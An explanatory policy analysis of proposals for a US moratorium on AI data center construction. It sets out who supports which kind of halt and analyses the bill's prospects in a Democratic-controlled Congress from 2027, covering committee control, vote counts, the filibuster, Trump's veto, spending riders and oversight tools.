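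Unions have reasons both to support and to oppose a moratorium. The Moratorium Act would require data centers to create union jobs once construction resumed, but it would first stop the construction work that accounts for most of the employment. The AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, supported BAAJA. This puts it on the side of faster building, against most of the environmental groups that want a halt, although it is not a position on the moratorium itself. In July, Schumer assured union leaders that Democrats had not said to stop building, which also suggests that unions favor construction.

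### Halt first or regulate first

Even the politicians who want a halt don't want the same one.

| Who | Where | How long construction or approvals would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez | Nationwide | Until Congress regulates AI and meets the bill's other conditions |
| Pallone, if rules fail | Nationwide | Until data centers no longer harm air, water or power bills |
| Hawley | Nationwide | Until Congress guarantees no rate increases |
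| Warnock | Georgia | Until a project can show no higher bills, no pollution and no secret deals |
| Hinojosa | Texas | Until the legislature passes protections |
| Hochul | New York, state permits | Until the state finishes its study, or one year |

Only Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would make construction depend on regulating AI itself. The other supporters of a halt would let construction resume once the data centers' costs and harms are addressed in some way, and many opponents say they want those addressed too. Guthrie, Castor, Schumer and Trump accept that ordinary customers shouldn't pay for a data center's power. The industry disputes how much it is to blame for high prices but has endorsed a payment rule.

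They disagree most about whether construction should continue while governments write the rules. Jones and Sanders expect data centers to be built too quickly for any regulation to prevent most of the harm. Castor thinks it is unreasonable to stop everything, and Guthrie thinks the delay would help China. Matt Hasan, an economist whom Newsweek interviewed about Hawley's plan, thought developers should pay the added costs but called a national halt "blunt and economically costly." He distinguished between "a coalition demanding accountability and one prepared to halt construction nationally." The first coalition already includes most of Congress, while Ocasio-Cortez's bill for a national halt had ten House sponsors when she introduced it.

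## The path of a moratorium through Congress from 2027

The Moratorium Act, which McGovern and Pingree want Congress to pass, will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, the day their party takes control. Supporters can reintroduce it that day, but they will have to gather cosponsors again. To become law, the bill would need a majority of the House, 60 senators, and either President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers. Supporters are about 200 votes short in the House alone.

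| Step | Who decides | Votes needed | Visible support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reintroduction | Any member of each chamber | None | Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez |
| House committee | Energy and Commerce, probably under Pallone | A majority of the committee | Pallone and Ocasio-Cortez |
| Terms of debate | Rules Committee, in practice the speaker | A majority of the committee | McGovern |
| House passage | The full House | 218 | About 18 |
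| Senate committee | Commerce, probably under Cantwell | A majority of the committee | None |
| Ending Senate debate | The full Senate | 60 | Sanders, and Hawley on other terms |
| Signature | President Trump | – | He opposes pauses |
| Override of a veto | Both chambers | 290 and 67 | As above |

### Reintroduction and the House committees

Reintroducing the bill would be easy, because any member can introduce one without permission. Ed Tarnowski of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Edwards that someone would probably propose something similar in the new Congress, but it was "unclear how much steam it will gain." In a new version, the sponsors could add the penalty, grace period or end date that the first one lacks.

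The bill would then go to committee. In June the House sent it to Energy and Commerce and, because of its ban on exporting AI hardware, also to Foreign Affairs. According to the bill's official record, Foreign Affairs would have it "for a period to be subsequently determined by the Speaker." The Speaker could therefore give Foreign Affairs a short deadline or let the bill sit there. The sponsors could avoid the second committee by dropping the export ban, but then American developers could send their chips to data centers abroad.

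The Energy and Commerce Committee matters more. Its chair chooses which bills get a hearing and which go to a markup, the session where members amend a bill and vote on it. Guthrie, who is chair until January, has used that power for bills on cost rules. Pallone, the ranking member, is in line to succeed him.

### Pallone's endorsement and his plan

On June 24, 2026, the day Ocasio-Cortez introduced her bill, Pallone called for a national moratorium. He spoke at a session where the energy subcommittee was voting on modest bills to protect ratepayers, which he supported but considered too weak. Siegel (2026), in *Pallone calls for national data center moratorium*, described him as the most powerful congressional Democrat with jurisdiction over energy and the environment to back the policy.

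Pallone drew much of his case from his own district in central New Jersey. According to his office, he said that Asbury Park, Red Bank, Old Bridge and Sayreville had all sought moratoriums, and that New Brunswick had stopped a data center plan after residents opposed it. He said Congress should "follow in their footsteps." In the statement published by House Energy and Commerce Democrats, he complained that officials were approving data centers without any analysis of their water use. He objected to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) speeding up its approval of chemicals for data centers, including new PFAS, a family of compounds that break down very slowly.

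His colleagues did not back his surprise call. A week later, Siegel and Portuondo reported that it was "gaining little traction" and that the idea still seemed "radioactive" despite bipartisan concern about data centers.

By late July Pallone had changed the order of the steps. He told Siegel that as chair he would first pursue "federal guardrails," meaning pollution rules, standards for where data centers can be built, and protections for ratepayers. "If we can't achieve that," he said, "then the possibility of a moratorium out there is certainly real." He contrasted this with New York, where the pause came before the rules. "You could do it either way," he said. He had no bill yet, because his staff were still gathering information from the companies.

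This is very different from the Moratorium Act, which would impose the halt first. Pallone was not among that bill's sponsors in late August, although he had endorsed a moratorium on the day the bill appeared. If he does pursue a halt, he may well write his own bill around his condition that data centers stop harming air and water and raising power bills. Such a bill could avoid referral to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. In the Senate, it might go to Heinrich's energy committee, which received the GRID Act, instead of to Commerce.

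The plan has a weakness as a threat, because a moratorium would need votes that the milder guardrails bill couldn't get. If Democrats on the committee can't agree on guardrails, they are unlikely to agree on something stricter. If Senate Republicans or Trump reject the guardrails, they will reject a halt too. The threat makes more sense over a longer period, because a company that expects a Democratic president in 2029 might accept federal rules in 2027 to make a later halt less likely.

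Pallone would also have to win over his own committee. If it keeps its 54 seats, he would need 28 votes with every member present. Ocasio-Cortez sits on the committee, but none of the bill's other known sponsors did when the current Congress began. Castor, the senior Democrat on its energy subcommittee, opposes a halt. Siegel said that it "may be problematic" for a committee leader to pursue a contentious policy that most of the party does not share.

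### What McGovern could do as chair of the Rules Committee

Most major bills reach the House floor under a resolution that the Rules Committee writes. The resolution sets how long members may debate the bill and which amendments they may offer. The House has to adopt the resolution by majority vote before taking up the bill. McGovern chaired the committee from 2019 to 2023, when Democrats last held the House, and is in line to chair it again.

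McGovern could not bring the Moratorium Act to a vote on his own. The majority party normally holds nine of the Rules Committee's 13 seats, and the Democratic leader picks the party's members, so they rarely defy the speaker. Even if seven of them sided with McGovern, the speaker would still control the floor schedule, and 218 members would still have to adopt the committee's resolution. Jeffries, now the speaker-designate, has never endorsed a halt.

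As a smaller step, McGovern could, with Jeffries's consent, let Ocasio-Cortez offer the moratorium as an amendment to an energy bill. He could also waive the House rules that might block it, such as the requirement that an amendment concern the same subject as the bill. That would produce the recorded vote he asked for in September. The amendment would almost certainly fail, but campaigners would learn where every member stood.

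Jeffries has reasons to refuse a vote. The party had gained 44 seats by the time it reached 258, according to Curran's *Democrats Secure Largest House Majority of 21st Century*. Members who have just won Republican districts may not want to choose publicly between construction unions and angry neighbors of data centers. Others, like Lawrence, would welcome the vote because they ran on the issue.

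A discharge petition would bypass the committees and the speaker. If a committee has held a bill for 30 days on which the House was in session, members can force it to the floor by collecting 218 signatures. The signatures are public, so a petition would show how much support the moratorium had. But a petition needs as many members as passing the bill does, and some who would vote yes won't sign against their leaders' wishes.

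### The count in the House

In late August, the bill's legislative record listed 15 House members as sponsors, all Democrats, including Ocasio-Cortez. Five of them had joined since June, including Maxine Waters of California, the top Democrat on the Financial Services Committee. Summer Lee of Pennsylvania was a cosponsor by early October, as Deto (2026) reported in *Summer Lee wants a pause on new data centers*, bringing the total to at least 16.

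At least two of the 16 will leave the House in January. Bonnie Watson Coleman of New Jersey is retiring, and her seat was won by Hamawy, who spoke at the November press conference. Jesús García of Illinois did not run again. Adding Pingree, Lawrence and Hamawy to the remaining 14 gives 17 supporters, and Pallone would make 18 if support for some national halt counts as support for this one. Maxwell Frost, who defended the idea early but was not on the August list, might be a nineteenth. Any other departures among the 14 would lower the total, and newly elected members who have not yet spoken could raise it.

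A moratorium bill needs 218 votes to pass the House if every member votes. Democrats had won 260 seats as of December 4, with two races uncalled, according to *Democrats Have Secured the Largest House Majority in More Than 30 Years* (Lee, 2026). In principle, they could pass the bill even if every Republican and 42 Democrats opposed it.

In December, 46 House Democrats voted for BAAJA, which suggests that more than 42 would oppose a moratorium. If 46 Democrats voted against one in the new House, the other 214 would be four votes short of a majority even if they all voted yes. Some of the 46 might accept both faster permits for power lines and a halt on data centers, but Castor's and Jeffries's caution shows that resistance extends well beyond the members who supported BAAJA.

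The moderates' own proposal also falls well short of a halt. The New Democrat Coalition, a group of more than 100 centrist House Democrats, has asked for language in the fiscal year 2027 spending bills that would give the Energy Department 18 months to write a national plan for data centers. The department would consult utilities, local governments, consumer advocates and data center operators. The coalition says it wants to keep the United States in the lead in digital innovation while managing the demands on infrastructure. If even half of its members voted against a moratorium, Democrats could not pass one alone.

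A big majority also weakens the progressives' bargaining position. Michele Swers, who teaches American government at Georgetown University, told Lee that small subsets of a party can "wield a lot of influence" when its majority is narrow. With 260 seats, Democratic leaders lose a party-line vote only if at least 43 of their members join all the Republicans, so eighteen supporters of a moratorium can't block the party's other bills to force a vote on theirs.

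### The Senate

Sanders's bill had no cosponsors in April, according to Legisletter's *S. 4214* (2026). Several Democratic senators want stricter rules for data centers, and Raphael Warnock wants a moratorium in Georgia, but Sanders is the only member of the caucus who has clearly and publicly committed to this national moratorium.

The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, whose top Democrat, Maria Cantwell, dismissed the idea a year ago. If she becomes chair, she can decline to schedule it. The majority leader can place a bill on the Senate's calendar without a committee vote, but Schumer has said that his caucus has not told anyone to stop building.

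The bill would face the filibuster on the Senate floor. Senators can prolong debate on most bills indefinitely, and ending debate takes 60 votes. Stevenson's *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* counts 56 members in the incoming Democratic caucus, including two independents, after Mary Peltola's victory in Alaska. A united caucus would need four Republican votes, but the caucus is divided. Without Fetterman and Cantwell, it would need six.

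Hawley is the only Republican senator who has called for a national moratorium, and his would end once Congress guaranteed that electricity rates would not rise. A compromise would probably need a similar condition, because most Republicans would find the Moratorium Act's other conditions harder to accept. Sarah Binder, a political scientist at the Brookings Institution who studies the filibuster, told Stevenson that a bill written to win four Republicans might move far enough from the Democrats' starting point to attract a dozen or more, since few senators are near the center. A moratorium limited to electricity costs could conceivably do the same, but it would keep little of the idea that construction should wait for AI regulation.

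Democrats could also abolish the filibuster by majority vote. Binder doubted that they would, because doing so would not overcome Trump's veto and would let a future Republican majority pass its own bills with 51 votes. It would change little for the moratorium, because the bill is far short of even 51 votes.

### Trump's veto

Trump would almost certainly veto a national halt, since he has opposed even New York's much narrower pause.

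An override takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators at full attendance. If none of their members defect, Democrats, with 260 House seats, would need 30 Republicans in the House, or 28 if they win both undecided races, and 11 in the Senate. If 46 House Democrats and two Democratic senators voted no, the override would need 76 Republicans in the House and 13 in the Senate. So far, one Republican senator has asked for a national moratorium of any kind.

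Stevenson paraphrased Philip Wallach, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, as saying that coalitions large enough to override Trump "no longer looked inconceivable," particularly on bills that return power from the president to Congress. A construction ban would instead restrict private companies. Republicans would have to defy the president to support it, and many could point to the cost rules in BAAJA as proof that they had already acted.

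The more plausible way past the veto is for Trump to change his mind. His administration has already gone beyond its voluntary pledge on power costs, and an election result like November's could move it further. But his objection that pauses help China applies to short pauses as well as long ones.

### A rider in the Interior spending bill

Pingree could do more as chair of the subcommittee that writes the Interior Department's annual spending bill than as a supporter of the Moratorium Act. Her subcommittee could pursue a much smaller halt through a rider, a provision that forbids an agency to spend money on some activity. A one-sentence rider could prohibit any use of the bill's funds to approve a data center on public land.

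The same bill funds the Forest Service, so a rider could cover roughly the land in Dexter's proposed ban. If the rider barred officials from spending salary money on an application, they couldn't approve it. The rider would not undo the approval already given for the Nevada site or apply to private land, where companies build nearly all data centers. It would expire with the fiscal year unless Congress renewed it.

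Congress has renewed some riders for decades, though they began as temporary measures. Starting with the 1982 fiscal year, it used riders in the Interior bill to block new oil leases in some waters off the U.S. coast, and it kept renewing and widening them until 2008. Presidents of both parties signed those bills because they wanted the rest of the money. Since 1994, another rider has stopped the Interior Department from accepting new applications to buy mining land cheaply under an 1872 law.

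The bill also funds the EPA, which gives Pingree a second target. Siegel reported that the agency had proposed to let data centers begin construction before they secured permits and to curtail public engagement requirements. A rider could bar the EPA from spending money to finish or carry out those rules. This would restore an obstacle to construction on private land but fall far short of a ban.

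House Democrats could put the rider in their version of the bill, and McGovern's committee could protect it from objections on the floor. Jeff Merkley, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the Senate version, tried to keep data centers off public land during the BAAJA debate. Like other legislation, the final bill would need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. But to veto the one-sentence rider, Trump would have to veto the whole bill, including funding for the national parks. He might do that, or Republican senators might insist on removing the rider first, as negotiators do with many riders every year.

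The first Interior bill the new majority writes from the beginning will cover fiscal year 2028, which starts on October 1, 2027. If Congress adjourns without finishing the fiscal 2027 bill, Pingree could try sooner.

### A package of guardrails

Nearly every member of the House has already supported rules on energy costs, and the election had much to do with their failure in the Senate in September. Husted asked the Senate to pass the Ratepayer Protection Act by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and Heinrich objected. Democrats argued that the bill didn't go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Another consideration was that passing it would have given Husted a win on the defining issue of his race, according to a Punchbowl News report quoted by Goddard (2026) in *Senate Democrats Block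 Data Center Bill*. Husted has since lost, so that consideration no longer applies.

Democrats have stronger bills ready. Tarnowski mentioned the GRID Act and the GRID Savings Act; the latter would make sites of 150 MW or more cover the grid costs they cause. He expected many congressional Democrats to find voluntary standards insufficient. Lauren Bridges of the University of Virginia told Edwards that she expected reforms in electricity rates, environmental protection and the approval process. Changes to the approval process could include independent studies of a project's impact and an end to the nondisclosure agreements that keep residents from learning about it.

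In the Senate, Hawley coauthored the GRID Act, and Katie Britt of Alabama has said she wants the companies' pledge written into law. At least for a bill about costs, they are two of the four Republicans a united Democratic caucus would need. Republicans would find it much harder to support pollution rules and a local veto.

But Democrats gave up their best leverage on December 3, when Trump signed the bill to speed up permits. PBS News' *Senate returns to Capitol Hill days after Democrats win back control* (2026) had reported on November 9 that the bill would be the Senate's first major business after the election. Republicans and the industry badly wanted faster permits, and Democrats could have offered them in 2027 in return for stricter rules on data centers. Democrats did get the payment requirement in BAAJA, which covers the part of Pallone's plan with the widest support. The parts he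 has left, on siting and pollution, divide the parties.

### Must-pass bills and budget rules

Congress has to fund the government every year, and it has passed a defense authorization bill every year since the 1960s. Members often attach proposals to these bills that could not pass alone. A moratorium attached to one would still need 218 representatives and 60 senators, since anyone who objected could try to remove it. But a president who wanted to veto the moratorium would have to veto the rest of the bill too. In December 2020 Trump vetoed a defense bill over provisions he disliked, and Congress overrode him with large majorities from both parties because those members wanted the whole bill. Many of the same Republicans would have voted with him if the bill had included a national construction ban.

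Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain tax and spending measures by simple majority. Its rules exclude provisions whose budget effects are merely incidental, so a construction ban would not qualify, though a tax on data centers' electricity use probably would. Trump could veto the tax too. Binder described reconciliation in these conditions as "a messaging tool, not a legislative tool."

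Congress can also cancel a recent agency rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, using a resolution that can't be filibustered. If the EPA completes its plan to let construction start before permits are issued, House and Senate Democrats could pass such a resolution without any Republican votes. The resolution would then go to Trump, who could veto it to protect his own EPA's rule. Michael Thorning of the Bipartisan Policy Center told Stevenson that he expected Democrats to force votes of this kind on energy and other subjects.

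### Hearings, subpoenas and nominations

Congress can investigate data centers without Trump's agreement, and Pallone has already chosen his first subject, the two Colossus sites in Memphis. In late July he wrote to Elon Musk demanding data on the sites' emissions, power and water and permit records for the turbines, and asked to visit both sites. He could not compel Musk to comply as ranking member, but as chair he could issue a subpoena.

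The committee could subpoena much of the information that the Moratorium Act's quarterly reports would contain, though only about the companies it pursued. Contracts with utilities would show who is paying for new power lines. Records of water use and generator emissions could help towns write their own rules and serve as evidence in residents' lawsuits.

A company that refuses to comply with a House subpoena can delay for a long time. The House can hold it in contempt, but the Justice Department, which has taken xAI's side in the Mississippi case, decides whether to prosecute. The House could also sue to enforce the subpoena, but that can take years. Most companies cooperate before that point because they have other business with Congress.

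The Senate also controls confirmations. It could refuse to confirm a nominee to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates the interstate grid, unless it received a commitment on who pays to connect data centers. Casey Burgat, who directs the legislative affairs program at George Washington University, told Stevenson that confirmations were the main power Democrats could use alone. He expected investigations to have the most immediate effect, because he saw little room for bipartisan lawmaking.

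This could raise the cost and risk of the most controversial projects, and some developers might change their plans in response, but it would not force anyone to stop building.

### What forecasters expect

People who follow Congress have consistently doubted that a moratorium would become law. Daly saw little chance for the bill in March, and Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) gave it "long odds" in June because the administration was pushing to build faster. Both assessments concerned a Republican Congress. In July, Siegel considered a possible Democratic House and still thought aggressive regulation, whether guardrails or a halt, was unlikely to become law. He had doubted that Democrats would take the Senate, and although they did, the president can still veto a bill.

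Predictions made since the election are more about what Democrats will attempt than what they will enact. Wallach expects them to pass some popular proposals that they know Trump will veto, to show voters what they would do after the 2028 election. A national moratorium could be one of these, but it would have to compete with bills that unite the party better, such as binding cost rules.

Judging by the votes, the Moratorium Act has perhaps a 1 percent chance of becoming law before January 2029, and most of that chance depends on Trump reversing himself. A House vote on a national halt is much more likely, especially as an amendment. A rider limited to federal land has a real chance of becoming law, though it too would need Republican help.

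The important date for supporters may be January 2029, when a new president takes office. But 350.org projects that by then developers will have finished many of the sites now planned or under construction, so a moratorium would come too late to stop them.

### Signs of movement in early 2027

Several decisions in the first months would show whether these odds are changing:

- **The opening days.** The speaker reserves the lowest House bill numbers for the party's priorities. If the moratorium received one, or appeared in the 100-day agenda that Democrats are preparing, Jeffries would have changed his position. Fifty sponsors in January would also be a surprise, since the first version had 16 after more than three months.
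- **Pallone's first bill.** His guardrails could include a halt that begins automatically if states or agencies miss a deadline. That would make his threat part of the law, so he would not need to win a second vote. A bill with no such provision would suggest that he had given the idea up.
- **A second Republican senator.** Hawley has had no public company since November. Another Republican would matter more than several new Democratic cosponsors, because the 60-vote threshold requires at least four.
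- **The Interior spending bill.** House subcommittees usually write their bills in late spring and early summer. The text will show whether Pingree has included a limit on data centers, and the Senate's version will show whether it has any chance of surviving.
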